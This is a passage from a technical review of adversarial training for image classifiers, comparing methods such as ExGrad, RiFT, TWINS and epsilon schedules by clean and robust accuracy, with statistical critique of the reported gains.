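A negative coefficient doesn't usually make the network worse on clean images at that step, because the attacked gradients can contain part of the clean gradient themselves. Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0) and both attacked gradients are (0.8, 0.6). With a coefficient of −0.3 for the clean gradient and a total of 1.3 for the others, the update is:

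```
−0.3 × (1, 0)  +  1.3 × (0.8, 0.6)  =  (0.74, 0.78)
```

The first number is positive, so the step still lowers the clean loss. Ye and colleagues measured this component during the last 50 epochs. With R = 0.8, it averaged 0.73 of the clean gradient and was never negative. With R = 1.2, it averaged 0.15 of the clean gradient and was negative for 22% of updates. In these runs, the attacked gradients evidently agreed with the clean one more often than one might expect from the two-weight example at the start.

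### Why opposite remedies can both report gains

The methods give different updates for some gradients. For the pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the conflict-aware rule with γ = 0.9 would add 0.44 times the clean gradient, while ExGrad would typically subtract some of it. But Xue and colleagues want to protect clean accuracy, while ExGrad is designed to improve the margins of attacked images.

Ye and colleagues also fixed the clean coefficient at each of four values and let the method choose the other two coefficients. The results are for CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-28-4, a fairly small network.

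| Coefficient of the clean gradient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

Adding the clean gradient raises clean accuracy, and subtracting it raises accuracy under PGD. Whether a remedy appears to help can therefore depend on which accuracy is measured and which attack is used. When Ye and colleagues raised R from 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy under PGD rose from 56.51% to 59.23%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.25% to 49.96%, and clean accuracy dropped by 4 points.

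On CIFAR-100 with R = 0.8, ExGrad beat AWP on both clean accuracy (57.80% against 53.96%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (27.53% against 25.78%), so a trade-off between the two doesn't explain all of its results. Each epoch takes 1.45 times as long as with AWP, but the trained network is no slower to run.

### Two networks that train side by side

Another way to avoid conflicting updates is to give the objectives separate weights. Separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images do this for a small part of a network. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, trained two complete networks, a clean network F and a robust network G. Each learns from the labels and from the other's output:

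```
loss of G  =  (1 − α) · L( G(x + δ), y )  +  α · D( F(x), G(x + δ) )
loss of F  =  (1 − α) · L( F(x), y )      +  α · D( G(x + δ), F(x) )
```

D is the KL divergence, as in TRADES. PGD searches for a change δ that maximises G's loss, so it tends to produce images that G gets wrong and on which the two networks disagree. Both networks then take a training step. The clean loss affects G's weights only through F's probabilities, which carry more information than a label. For a picture of a cat, F might give "dog" a much higher probability than "truck". The developer discards F after training, so F adds computation only during training.

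The weight α sets how strongly each network is trained to imitate the other. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased G's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.93% to 55.12% and lowered its clean accuracy by only about a point, to 84.87%. F's clean accuracy fell more, from 95.29% to 90.12%. At α = 1, neither network used the labels, and both had an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing.

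On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 68.20% clean accuracy and 44.29% under 100-step PGD. Arani and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on attacked images alone with the same settings, and it reached 65.70% and 42.36%, about 2 points lower on each measure. The perturbation budget was 2/255, half that of the RobustBench track. They reported no AutoAttack results, and no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary.

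As the perturbation budget grew, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network under 100-step PGD fell steadily, to 5.74% at 25/255 and to zero at 100/255. Accuracy should fall this way when the attack's gradients are informative, but the conflict-aware network failed this check.

### Changing what the network has to match

TRADES and similar methods push a network to give the same output for an image and its attacked copy. Two recent methods relax this requirement. Wang and Liu (ICCV 2025) base theirs on the claim that adversarial training learns hard adversarial samples too thoroughly. Hard samples are attacked images that still fool the trained network.

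To test this, Wang and Liu measured how much an attack changed the network's raw class scores, separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the scores changed more for misclassified images, as expected. After PGD training, they changed less for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Wang and Liu conclude that the network already keeps its output stable on the misclassified images, and gets them wrong because the decision boundary is too close to them. More pressure towards identical outputs would then train the network to ignore the perturbation instead of moving the boundary.

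The measurement supports this only partly. Wang and Liu compared absolute changes in the scores. A network may produce smaller scores for images it classifies with low confidence, and an attack would then change those scores less even if it had the same relative effect. Stable scores also don't mean that the network has learned the right class.

Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) trains a network to change its scores evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. It keeps the usual loss on the attacked image and adds a penalty based on the image halfway between the two. If the score for "cat" is 6 on the clean image and 2 on the attacked one, the halfway image should score 4. RPAT penalizes a network that scores 5.5 there, even though the total change is the same.

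Robust Alignment, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, also lets the output change within the budget as long as the predicted class stays the same. It attacks images near the decision boundary with only a tenth of the usual budget, since they had found that this barely affects robustness. It also adds a new penalty, which compares two blends:

1. The code makes two versions of an image by random cropping and flipping, and attacks both.
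2. It blends the two attacked versions pixel by pixel, for example 30% of one and 70% of the other, and runs the blend through the network.
3. It blends the network's outputs for the two unattacked versions in the same proportions. The penalty grows with the difference between this blended output and the output from step 2.

### Constrained training and the Pareto filter

None of these methods sets a limit on the clean loss, as constrained training does. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, apply this to a network that has already finished ordinary training, so the method is also a form of robust fine-tuning. With θ₀ as the original weights, they solve:

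```
minimise     ‖θ − θ₀‖²
subject to   the correct class has the highest score on every stored adversarial image
             clean loss(θ)  ≤  clean loss(θ₀) + ξ
```

The aim is to correct the network's errors on 10 to 50 stored adversarial images with the smallest possible change to its weights. The allowance ξ is zero in the strict version and slightly above zero if the developer accepts some loss of accuracy.

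The exact problem is too hard to solve for a real network, so the algorithm replaces each constraint with a linear approximation at the current weights and solves that simpler problem. It saves the resulting weights as a candidate, along with nine points on the line between them and the original weights. It then adds new approximations at the solution and repeats, usually 20 times.

A Pareto filter then removes every candidate that another one beats on one measure without being worse on the other. The measures are the clean training loss and the violation, which adds up how far the correct class falls short on each stored image. The values in this table are invented:

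| Candidate | Clean loss | Violation | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (original network) | 0.44 | 250 | stays |
| B | 0.46 | 20 | stays |
| C | 0.47 | 30 | removed, because B is better on both |
| D | 0.50 | 5 | stays |

To choose among the rest, Zhao and Kronqvist rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and minimise a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.2 on the clean loss, A scores 0.80, B 0.12 and D 0.20, so the algorithm returns B. They consider the filter more important than the exact weight, but B would beat C in any weighted sum with positive weights, so the filter affects the automatic choice only through the rescaling. The filter is more useful to a developer with a fixed limit on the clean loss. If the limit is 0.47, the developer can see at once that B is the best option.

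On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a small network with 40 adversarial images raised accuracy under PGD from 30.50% to 43.86%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.79% to 82.18%. The clean loss rose from 0.44 to 0.47 because the approximations and the final weighted choice don't strictly enforce the limit. The attack was weak, since it had only three steps and the network reached 30.50% accuracy under it before any robust training. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct many errors with little loss of clean accuracy, but not how robust the network is. Zhao and Kronqvist report no repeated runs.

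### Which gains exceed run-to-run variation

Training the same network again with a different random seed changes its accuracy by a few tenths of a point, and many of the reported gains are no larger. For two methods with three runs each and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the uncertainty of the difference between their averages is:

```
standard error  =  √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 3 )

ExGrad and AWP under AutoAttack:
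CIFAR-10:     √( (0.30² + 0.11²) / 3 )  =  0.18      gain: 0.18
CIFAR-100:    √( (0.19² + 0.23²) / 3 )  =  0.17      gain: 1.75
```

The CIFAR-10 gain is no larger than its standard error and could easily be chance, while the CIFAR-100 gain is ten times as large. With three runs per method, a difference has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to pass the usual 95% test, which is the threshold used in the table. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except for Adversarial Concurrent Training (ACT), where it is measured under 1,000-step PGD. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a model to give the same output on two attacked versions of an image.

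| Comparison | Data and network | Difference in clean accuracy | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGrad (R = 0.8) and AWP | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | +1.13, clear | +0.18, unclear |
| ExGrad (R = 0.8) and AWP | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | −0.83, clear | +0.47, unclear |
| ExGrad (R = 0.8) and AWP | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | +3.84, clear | +1.75, clear |
| ACT and TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.84, clear | +1.50, clear |
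| ACT and TRADES | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | +1.22, clear | −0.19, unclear |
| RPAT and PGD training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.28, unclear | +1.26, clear |
| Robust Alignment and PGD training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.77, clear | +1.20, clear |
| Robust Alignment and Cons-AT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.27, unclear | +0.22, unclear |

Wang and Liu published no standard deviations, so the RPAT row uses the ones Wang and colleagues later reported for the same baseline. This assumes that RPAT's results vary about as much as the baseline's.

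Whether a method shows an improvement often depends on the baseline. Robust Alignment clearly improves on plain PGD training, but its lead over Cons-AT is within the variation in results. ExGrad's gains on CIFAR-100 don't carry over to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its AutoAttack score there is 0.55 points higher than that of plain PGD training, too small a difference to be a clear gain, and its clean accuracy is 2.33 points lower. RPAT's results also depend on the method it extends. Adding it to MART lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.93% to 75.44% without clearly improving robustness.

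Gains also tend to shrink when the baseline is already strong. Wang and Liu added RPAT to ReBAT, a leading method for balancing the two accuracies, and report 82.63% clean accuracy and 51.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. The 2026 paper on Robust Alignment lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75%, which leaves almost no gain. Its own method, also built on ReBAT, reaches 82.76% and 51.65%. That lead would be clear if the runs varied as little as most in the table, but the comparison gives no standard deviations.

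## Sequential training: two stages in either order

Joint training needs an attack in every update, while training that begins with a clean stage needs one only in the later updates. The clean stage can often be replaced by downloading a pretrained network, because nearly all the widely used ones in public repositories are ordinary, non-robust networks. In either order, the second stage can undo the first. A loss on attacked images alone has no separate term to preserve clean accuracy, and a loss on clean images alone does nothing to preserve robustness.

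### A short robust stage after clean training

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a network on clean images for 200 epochs and then on attacked images for only 10. They kept the second stage short to limit overfitting. During long adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks early on test images and then declines.

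They traced part of this problem to the learning rate. In six fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained network, they halved the learning rate at regular intervals and varied only the length of the interval. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images and lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images. Their schedule, which they call "slow start, fast decay", therefore has three phases:

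1. The learning rate starts very small. The network has never seen attacked images, and large steps would overwrite what it learned from clean ones.
2. Over the first few epochs the rate rises smoothly, so the network adapts faster.
3. The rate then drops quickly, and training ends before the network has much time to overfit.

The table compares this method with PGD training from scratch. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

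| Data | Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | From scratch | WideResNet-28-10 | 62% | 20.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.15% | 23.29% |
| ImageNet | From scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% |
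| ImageNet | Fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% |

Jeddi and colleagues put the saving in computation at 8 to 10 times. On ImageNet, fine-tuning took 32 hours, compared with about 280 for training from scratch. On the CIFAR datasets it took 486 minutes, but this can't include the clean stage, which took about 750 minutes on its own for the same network:

```
robust stage only:         486 minutes      about 1/10 of the 5,000 from scratch
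both stages:     750 + 486 = 1,236 minutes    about 1/4
```

The tenfold saving therefore applies only to a developer who already has a clean-trained network. Including the time needed to train that network, the method reduces total training time by about three quarters.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. The CIFAR-10 baseline's training time of 5,418 minutes matches the figure Shafahi and colleagues published, so the baseline evidently comes from their paper rather than a new run. It also seems weak. In the MART experiments, the most robust checkpoint of a similar network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained from scratch with PGD, was about a point more robust and a point less accurate than the fine-tuned network. Stopping early may therefore bring much of the same benefit as a short second stage. On ImageNet, where both methods used ResNet-50, fine-tuning gained 1.5 points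 of clean accuracy and lost 2 points of robust accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues reported no AutoAttack results.

Their most useful finding may be that the robust stage works better when the starting network has had clean training on more data. When they replaced the ordinary ImageNet network with one whose clean training had used about a billion additional images, the same 32-hour robust stage gave 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, up 5 and 7.5 points. The robust stage still used only the standard ImageNet images. Attacking a billion images during training would take far too much computation, but a clean stage can use that many.

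### A weaker attacker in the second stage

Some developers can't accept any loss of clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked how much robustness a network can gain without becoming less accurate on clean images, with medical diagnosis and surgical robots in mind. They also started from a clean-trained network, but half of the images in their second stage were clean, so this stage is a form of joint training.

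They also made the attack gentler. PGD moves every pixel value by the same step, whether or not that value matters to the prediction. The regulated attack works differently:

1. It moves each value in proportion to its gradient. A value with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far.
2. After several such steps, it ranks the values by their gradients and undoes the changes to all but the highest. If it keeps a third of them, it alters about 1,000 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

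The robust stage became easier over time, as the limit on the attack fell from 2 to 0.5 during the first 50 epochs of fine-tuning and the last 10 epochs used only clean images.

A ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, going from 93.7% to 93.8%. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 45.0% to 64.9% at a budget of 2/255, but only from 5.6% to 10.9% at 8/255. The PGD accuracies are probably too high. The test attack took 20 steps, each one twentieth of the budget, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Another table in the paper lists a robust accuracy of 0.0% for ordinary training at 8/255, instead of 5.6%.

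The special attack also contributed little. In a comparison at matched attack strength, replacing it with PGD lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 90.6% and accuracy at 2/255 from 60.0% to 59.2%. The clean images in the second stage and the small budget probably did more to protect clean accuracy. The answer to Hou and colleagues' question is that, on CIFAR-10, a network can gain some resistance to very small changes without losing clean accuracy, but hardly any resistance to changes at the usual budget.

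### When robust fine-tuning fails to learn the task

In the experiments above, both stages used the same classes. But developers often download a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on a different task with far fewer images. The network then has to learn the task and become robust at the same time, with a new, randomly initialised output layer. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this with six ordinary pretrained networks and five datasets: Caltech-256 (varied objects), CUB (200 bird species), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), Stanford Cars (196 models) and Aircraft (100 variants).

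Robust fine-tuning at a fixed ε sometimes failed almost completely. Swin, a vision transformer, reached only 7.7% clean accuracy on Aircraft with ε = 4/255. Across the five datasets, robust fine-tuning at this ε lowered the clean accuracy of Swin and another transformer, ViT, by at least 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Even at ε = 1/255, clean accuracy fell by up to 14 points.

The training curves suggest that a delay in learning lowers the final accuracy. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it stayed close to guessing until around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Training lasted 50 epochs, so less than half remained for learning Aircraft. The correlation between longer delays and lower final accuracy was above 90%. Ngnawé and colleagues think that strong attacks early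 in training distort the pretrained features before the network can use them. The correlation fits this account but doesn't prove that the delay causes the low accuracy, and they leave open whether other causes contribute.

### Raising ε gradually

Their remedy is to let the network learn the task first and then strengthen the attack step by step. At epoch t, the budget is:

```
ε(t)  =  0                                    for t < T₁
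ε(t)  =  ε_goal · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁)        for T₁ ≤ t < T₂
ε(t)  =  ε_goal                               for t ≥ T₂
```

The values T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 are based on measurements of the hardest case, Swin on Aircraft, where ordinary fine-tuning took 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final accuracy and the average delay at a fixed ε was about 37 epochs. With a goal of 4/255, training runs as follows.

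1. Up to epoch 12, the network trains on clean images only and learns to tell the aircraft apart.
2. From epoch 12, the budget grows by 0.16/255 per epoch. At epoch 22 it is 1.6/255.
3. At epoch 37 it reaches 4/255 and stays there for the remaining 13 epochs.

To compare models, Ngnawé and colleagues also defined expected robustness. It is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to ε_goal, or the area under the accuracy curve divided by ε_goal. They estimated it from measurements at steps of 1/255. For a model with accuracies of 74%, 65%, 55%, 43% and 32% at budgets from 0 to 4/255 (invented values), the calculation is:

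```
expected robustness  =  ( 74/2 + 65 + 55 + 43 + 32/2 ) / 4  =  54
```

The table gives their results for Swin at 4/255. Robust accuracy is measured with 10 steps of the improved PGD attack from AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Fixed ε: clean / robust / expected | Schedule: clean / robust / expected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% / 6.1% | 73.8% / 32.0% / 53.8% |
| Cars | 60.2% / 29.7% / 44.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% / 66.4% |
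| CUB | 72.3% / 41.9% / 57.6% | 82.3% / 41.6% / 63.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0% / 57.2% / 69.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% / 72.0% |
| Dogs | 61.9% / 26.9% / 44.2% | 72.7% / 24.3% / 48.5% |

The full AutoAttack lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy on Aircraft and Cars by only about one percentage point. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate for the fixed ε and reused it for the schedule, so the schedule had no tuning advantage.

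The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. It lowered robust accuracy in nine of them, and in each of these, training with a fixed ε had already learned the task fairly well, with a clean accuracy of at least 56%. The schedule therefore prevents failed runs, but where fixed training works, it often gives up a little robustness for a large gain in clean accuracy. At 8/255, where fixed training usually failed, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in all but three combinations, though the level was still often low. For example, a ResNet-50 on Aircraft ended at 42.8% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy.

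The Dogs result also shows a limit of expected robustness, which rose by 4.3 points even though accuracy at the full budget fell by 2.6 points. Averaging over budgets makes sense if the strength of the disturbance varies at random. But an attacker who can use the whole budget has no reason to use less, so a developer with a fixed robustness requirement still has to check accuracy at that budget.

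### Curriculum training as the gradual version

The ε schedule is a form of curriculum learning, in which a network learns from easy examples before hard ones, because a weakly attacked image is easier to classify than a strongly attacked one. Under this schedule, the network switches from clean to robust training suddenly if T₁ and T₂ are equal, and gradually if they are far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues tried several settings for Swin on Cars at 4/255.

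| T₁ | T₂ | Course of training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | full ε from the start | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 5 | sudden switch at epoch 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 12 | 12 | sudden switch at epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 50 | steady rise over the whole run | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | short clean stage, then a rise | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 37 | standard setting | 84.7% | 43.2% |
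| 25 | 50 | long clean stage, then a rise | 84.3% | 24.8% |

The sudden switch at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and accuracy never recovered. Extending the clean stage until epoch 25 didn't help, and clean accuracy ended at 0.8%. Starting the rise at epoch 5 and finishing it at epoch 25 gave 5 points more robust accuracy than the standard setting, but 4 points less clean accuracy. Smaller differences mean little, because the paper gives two robust accuracies for the fixed ε, 31.9% here and 29.7% in the main comparison.

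Jeddi and colleagues also switched suddenly to full-strength attacks, yet their networks stayed accurate, probably because they restarted the learning rate at a very low value at the switch. In the runs on Cars, it was still fairly high. Taking small steps at first seems to solve the same problem as starting with weak attacks, but nobody has tested both methods on the same task.

A developer can automate the choice of T₁ by having ε start to rise once accuracy on held-out images stops improving, then continue to rise until the end of training. With this method, Swin reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy on Aircraft, close to its results with the standard schedule. Drawing ε at random for each epoch worked much worse, with 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, probably because strong attacks could still come early.

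Earlier studies of curricula mostly applied them to training from scratch. As Ngnawé and colleagues recount, *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) raised the number of attack steps over time instead of the budget, ε. Later experiments that raised ε had mixed results. One found little benefit for ResNets, another found gains only at the very large budget of 24/255, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy in transformers. In fine-tuning, raising ε helped convolutional networks as well. A gentle start matters less in training from scratch, perhaps because a network with random weights has no useful features to lose.

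### Changing only a few weights

If a robust stage can damage what a network already knows, one might try to change as little of the network as possible. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, looked at which weights adversarial training tries to change. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, the 5% with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total. Their method trains only those:

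1. For one epoch, it runs adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. It selects the top 5% of the weights in the transformer's main layers, which is 3.6% of the whole network.
3. It then runs adversarial fine-tuning for 40 epochs, updating the selected weights and freezing the rest.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. LoRA is a common alternative that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

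| Network | Weights updated | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | all | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| ViT-B | selected 3.6% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S | all | 83.09% | 40.53% |
| ViT-S | selected 3.7% | 78.13% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B | all | 72.00% | 35.92% |
| Swin-B | selected 4.8% | 67.37% | 33.20% |

The choice of weights matters. When Wang and colleagues trained a random 5% of ViT-B instead, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.41% to 11.92%. Selecting weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.36%.

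However, freezing most of the network left clean accuracy 2.5 to 5 points lower than full fine-tuning did, and full fine-tuning had itself lowered the clean accuracy of ViT-B from 96.26% to 85.04%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights leave too little flexibility for fitting clean images. On the two other networks, robust accuracy was also 2 to 3 points lower. The method reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but saved no time, because the attack still needs full passes through the network. It therefore helps fit robust fine-tuning onto smaller hardware but doesn't improve the trade-off.

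### Why clean fine-tuning can undo robustness

The reverse order starts with a robust network and trains it on clean images to recover accuracy. The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows what can go wrong. A robust classifier there gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and the weak features a weight of 0, for 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. But each weak feature slightly improves predictions on clean inputs, so clean fine-tuning raises all their weights a little. Suppose each reaches 0.005. For an input from class +1, the score is on average:

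```
sum of the weak features:                10,000 × 0.005 × 0.03  =  1.5    (standard deviation 0.5)

clean, strong feature wrong:             −1     +  1.5  =  +0.50    right in 84% of cases
attacked, strong feature right:          +0.94  −  1.5  =  −0.56    wrong in 87% of cases
```

The weak features now correct most errors of the strong one on clean inputs, but they also overrule it under attack. The same calculation for other weights gives:

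| Weight of each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.003 | 97% | 53% |
| 0.005 | 99% | 12% |

A change of half a percent of the strong feature's weight, spread over thousands of features, removes most of the robustness.

Real networks also lose robustness as they fit clean data. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured clean and robust accuracy every 50 steps early in training. They started from an ordinary, non-robust ViT pretrained on ImageNet and used a tiny PGD budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10% as training continued. The network seems to have used its pretrained features first and added fragile, task-specific ones later. Stopping early could keep some of that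 robustness but would give up some clean accuracy.

The study compared seven ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and linear probing updates only the output layer. The other five train a small number of parameters. BitFit changes only the bias terms, LoRA, Adapter and Compacter add small trainable parts inside the network, and (IA)³ rescales the network's internal activations. For each method, Li and colleagues took the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy reached during training (the Pareto front) and calculated the area under that front.

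| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | **0.21** | **0.10** | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | **0.34** | **0.15** | **0.09** |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

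BitFit did best on the two CIFAR datasets, whose classes are similar to those in the pretraining data, and Compacter did best on the three harder tasks. But Compacter led BitFit by only 0.01 on each of those tasks, so BitFit looks like a good choice on all five datasets. The paper's text gives some percentages for the wrong dataset. For example, Compacter's area on Caltech-256 is 24% above the average of the seven methods, not the 57.5% given in the text, which matches Dogs. Li and colleagues left adversarially trained networks to future work, so their results show how clean training reduces robustness, but not how fast an adversarially trained network would lose it.

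### RiFT: choosing a layer and a stopping point

In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues started from adversarially trained networks. They suspected that some layers matter little for robustness, so clean training could change those layers without reducing robustness much. Their method, RiFT, has three steps.

1. It measures each layer's importance. The code searches for the change to that layer's weights that raises the loss on attacked images most, where the change may be at most 10% as large as the weights themselves. The resulting rise in loss is the layer's criticality.
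2. It freezes the whole network except the least critical layer and trains that layer on clean images for 10 epochs at a low learning rate.
3. It moves back part of the way. The final weights lie on the straight line between the original weights θ_AT and the fine-tuned ones θ_FT:

```
θ  =  (1 − α) · θ_AT  +  α · θ_FT
```

RiFT chooses the α with the highest clean accuracy among those that lower robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

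Layers differ widely in criticality. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst change to another raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered accuracy under attack by 53.03 points, to almost zero.

For this network, RiFT raised clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44%, while accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed at about 53.6%. Across three networks and three datasets, the gain in clean accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The gain was smallest for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, where the robust network remained about 7 points less accurate than an ordinary one. RiFT also improved networks trained with joint methods, adding about 0.3 points for TRADES-trained networks on both CIFAR datasets and 2.8 points for a SCORE-trained network on CIFAR-100.

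That robust accuracy hardly moved is no surprise, since step 3 rules out any larger loss. It is more informative to see what happens when clean training changes other parts of the same ResNet-18:

| Layers trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| all | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
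| least critical layer (RiFT) | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |

Training all the layers on clean images lowered robust accuracy by only about 1 point and raised clean accuracy by 2 points. Ten epochs at a low learning rate therefore removed little of the robustness, although more epochs or a higher learning rate might remove much more. RiFT avoids that 1-point loss. This advantage may be partly due to an uneven comparison, because the models in the other rows lost more than 0.1 points and so evidently didn't have to meet the limit in step 3. Zhu and colleagues also picked checkpoints by their accuracy on the test images, which tends to make gains look slightly larger than they would be on new images.

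Along the first part of the line between the two sets of weights, standard and robust accuracy both rose, robust accuracy by about 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view of Tsipras and colleagues that accurate and robust classifiers rely on fundamentally different features. The joint rise shows that this network hadn't reached the limit of what it could learn. But that can happen even on a task where the two goals conflict, so such a small gain is weak evidence about whether they do.

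### Robust pretraining

A robust first stage can also prepare a network for an adversarial second stage. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) adversarially pretrained networks on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated or putting its shuffled pieces in order. They then fine-tuned the networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and compared combinations of ordinary and adversarial training in the two stages.

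Some robustness from pretraining survived clean fine-tuning. But adversarial fine-tuning contributed most of the robustness, and robust pretraining mainly made that fine-tuning faster. Networks with robust pretraining reached their best robust accuracy after 46 to 50 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 99 epochs for adversarial training from scratch. Pretraining on the best single puzzle also raised robust accuracy by 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points. These gains didn't depend on extra data, because Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images in both stages.

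Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, studied how to transfer a large robust network to smaller tasks. They took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned it with attacks at 8/255. They tried two ways of preserving its robustness: keeping its features close to the original ones, and continuing to train on some ImageNet images. Neither method improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy.

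TWINS preserves only the statistics in the batch normalisation layers, the means and variances that the network collected from attacked ImageNet images. In each update:

1. PGD attacks a batch of images, and the code splits the batch in half.
2. One half passes through the network with normalisation based on the current batch, as usual. The other half passes through the same weights with the stored ImageNet statistics.
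3. The two losses together update the shared weights.

After training, the developer uses only the version with the new statistics, so the method doesn't slow down the finished network. Xie and Yuille had also used two sets of normalisation layers, but to separate clean from attacked images, whereas in TWINS both halves are attacked.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning: clean / AutoAttack | TWINS: clean / AutoAttack |
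|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% / 48.46% | 91.24% / 49.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% / 23.47% | 70.72% / 26.73% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% / 43.85% | 76.86% / 43.69% |
| CUB | 65.74% / 22.82% | 68.09% / 22.33% |
| Dogs | 60.09% / 12.30% | 64.98% / 14.37% |

Clean accuracy rose on all five datasets, by 2.2 points on average, and robust accuracy rose on three. The stored statistics explain part of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both accuracies dropped, though on some datasets the result still beat ordinary fine-tuning. The fixed normalisation also produced larger gradients without making them noisier, which moved the network away from its starting point faster and reduced overfitting late in training.

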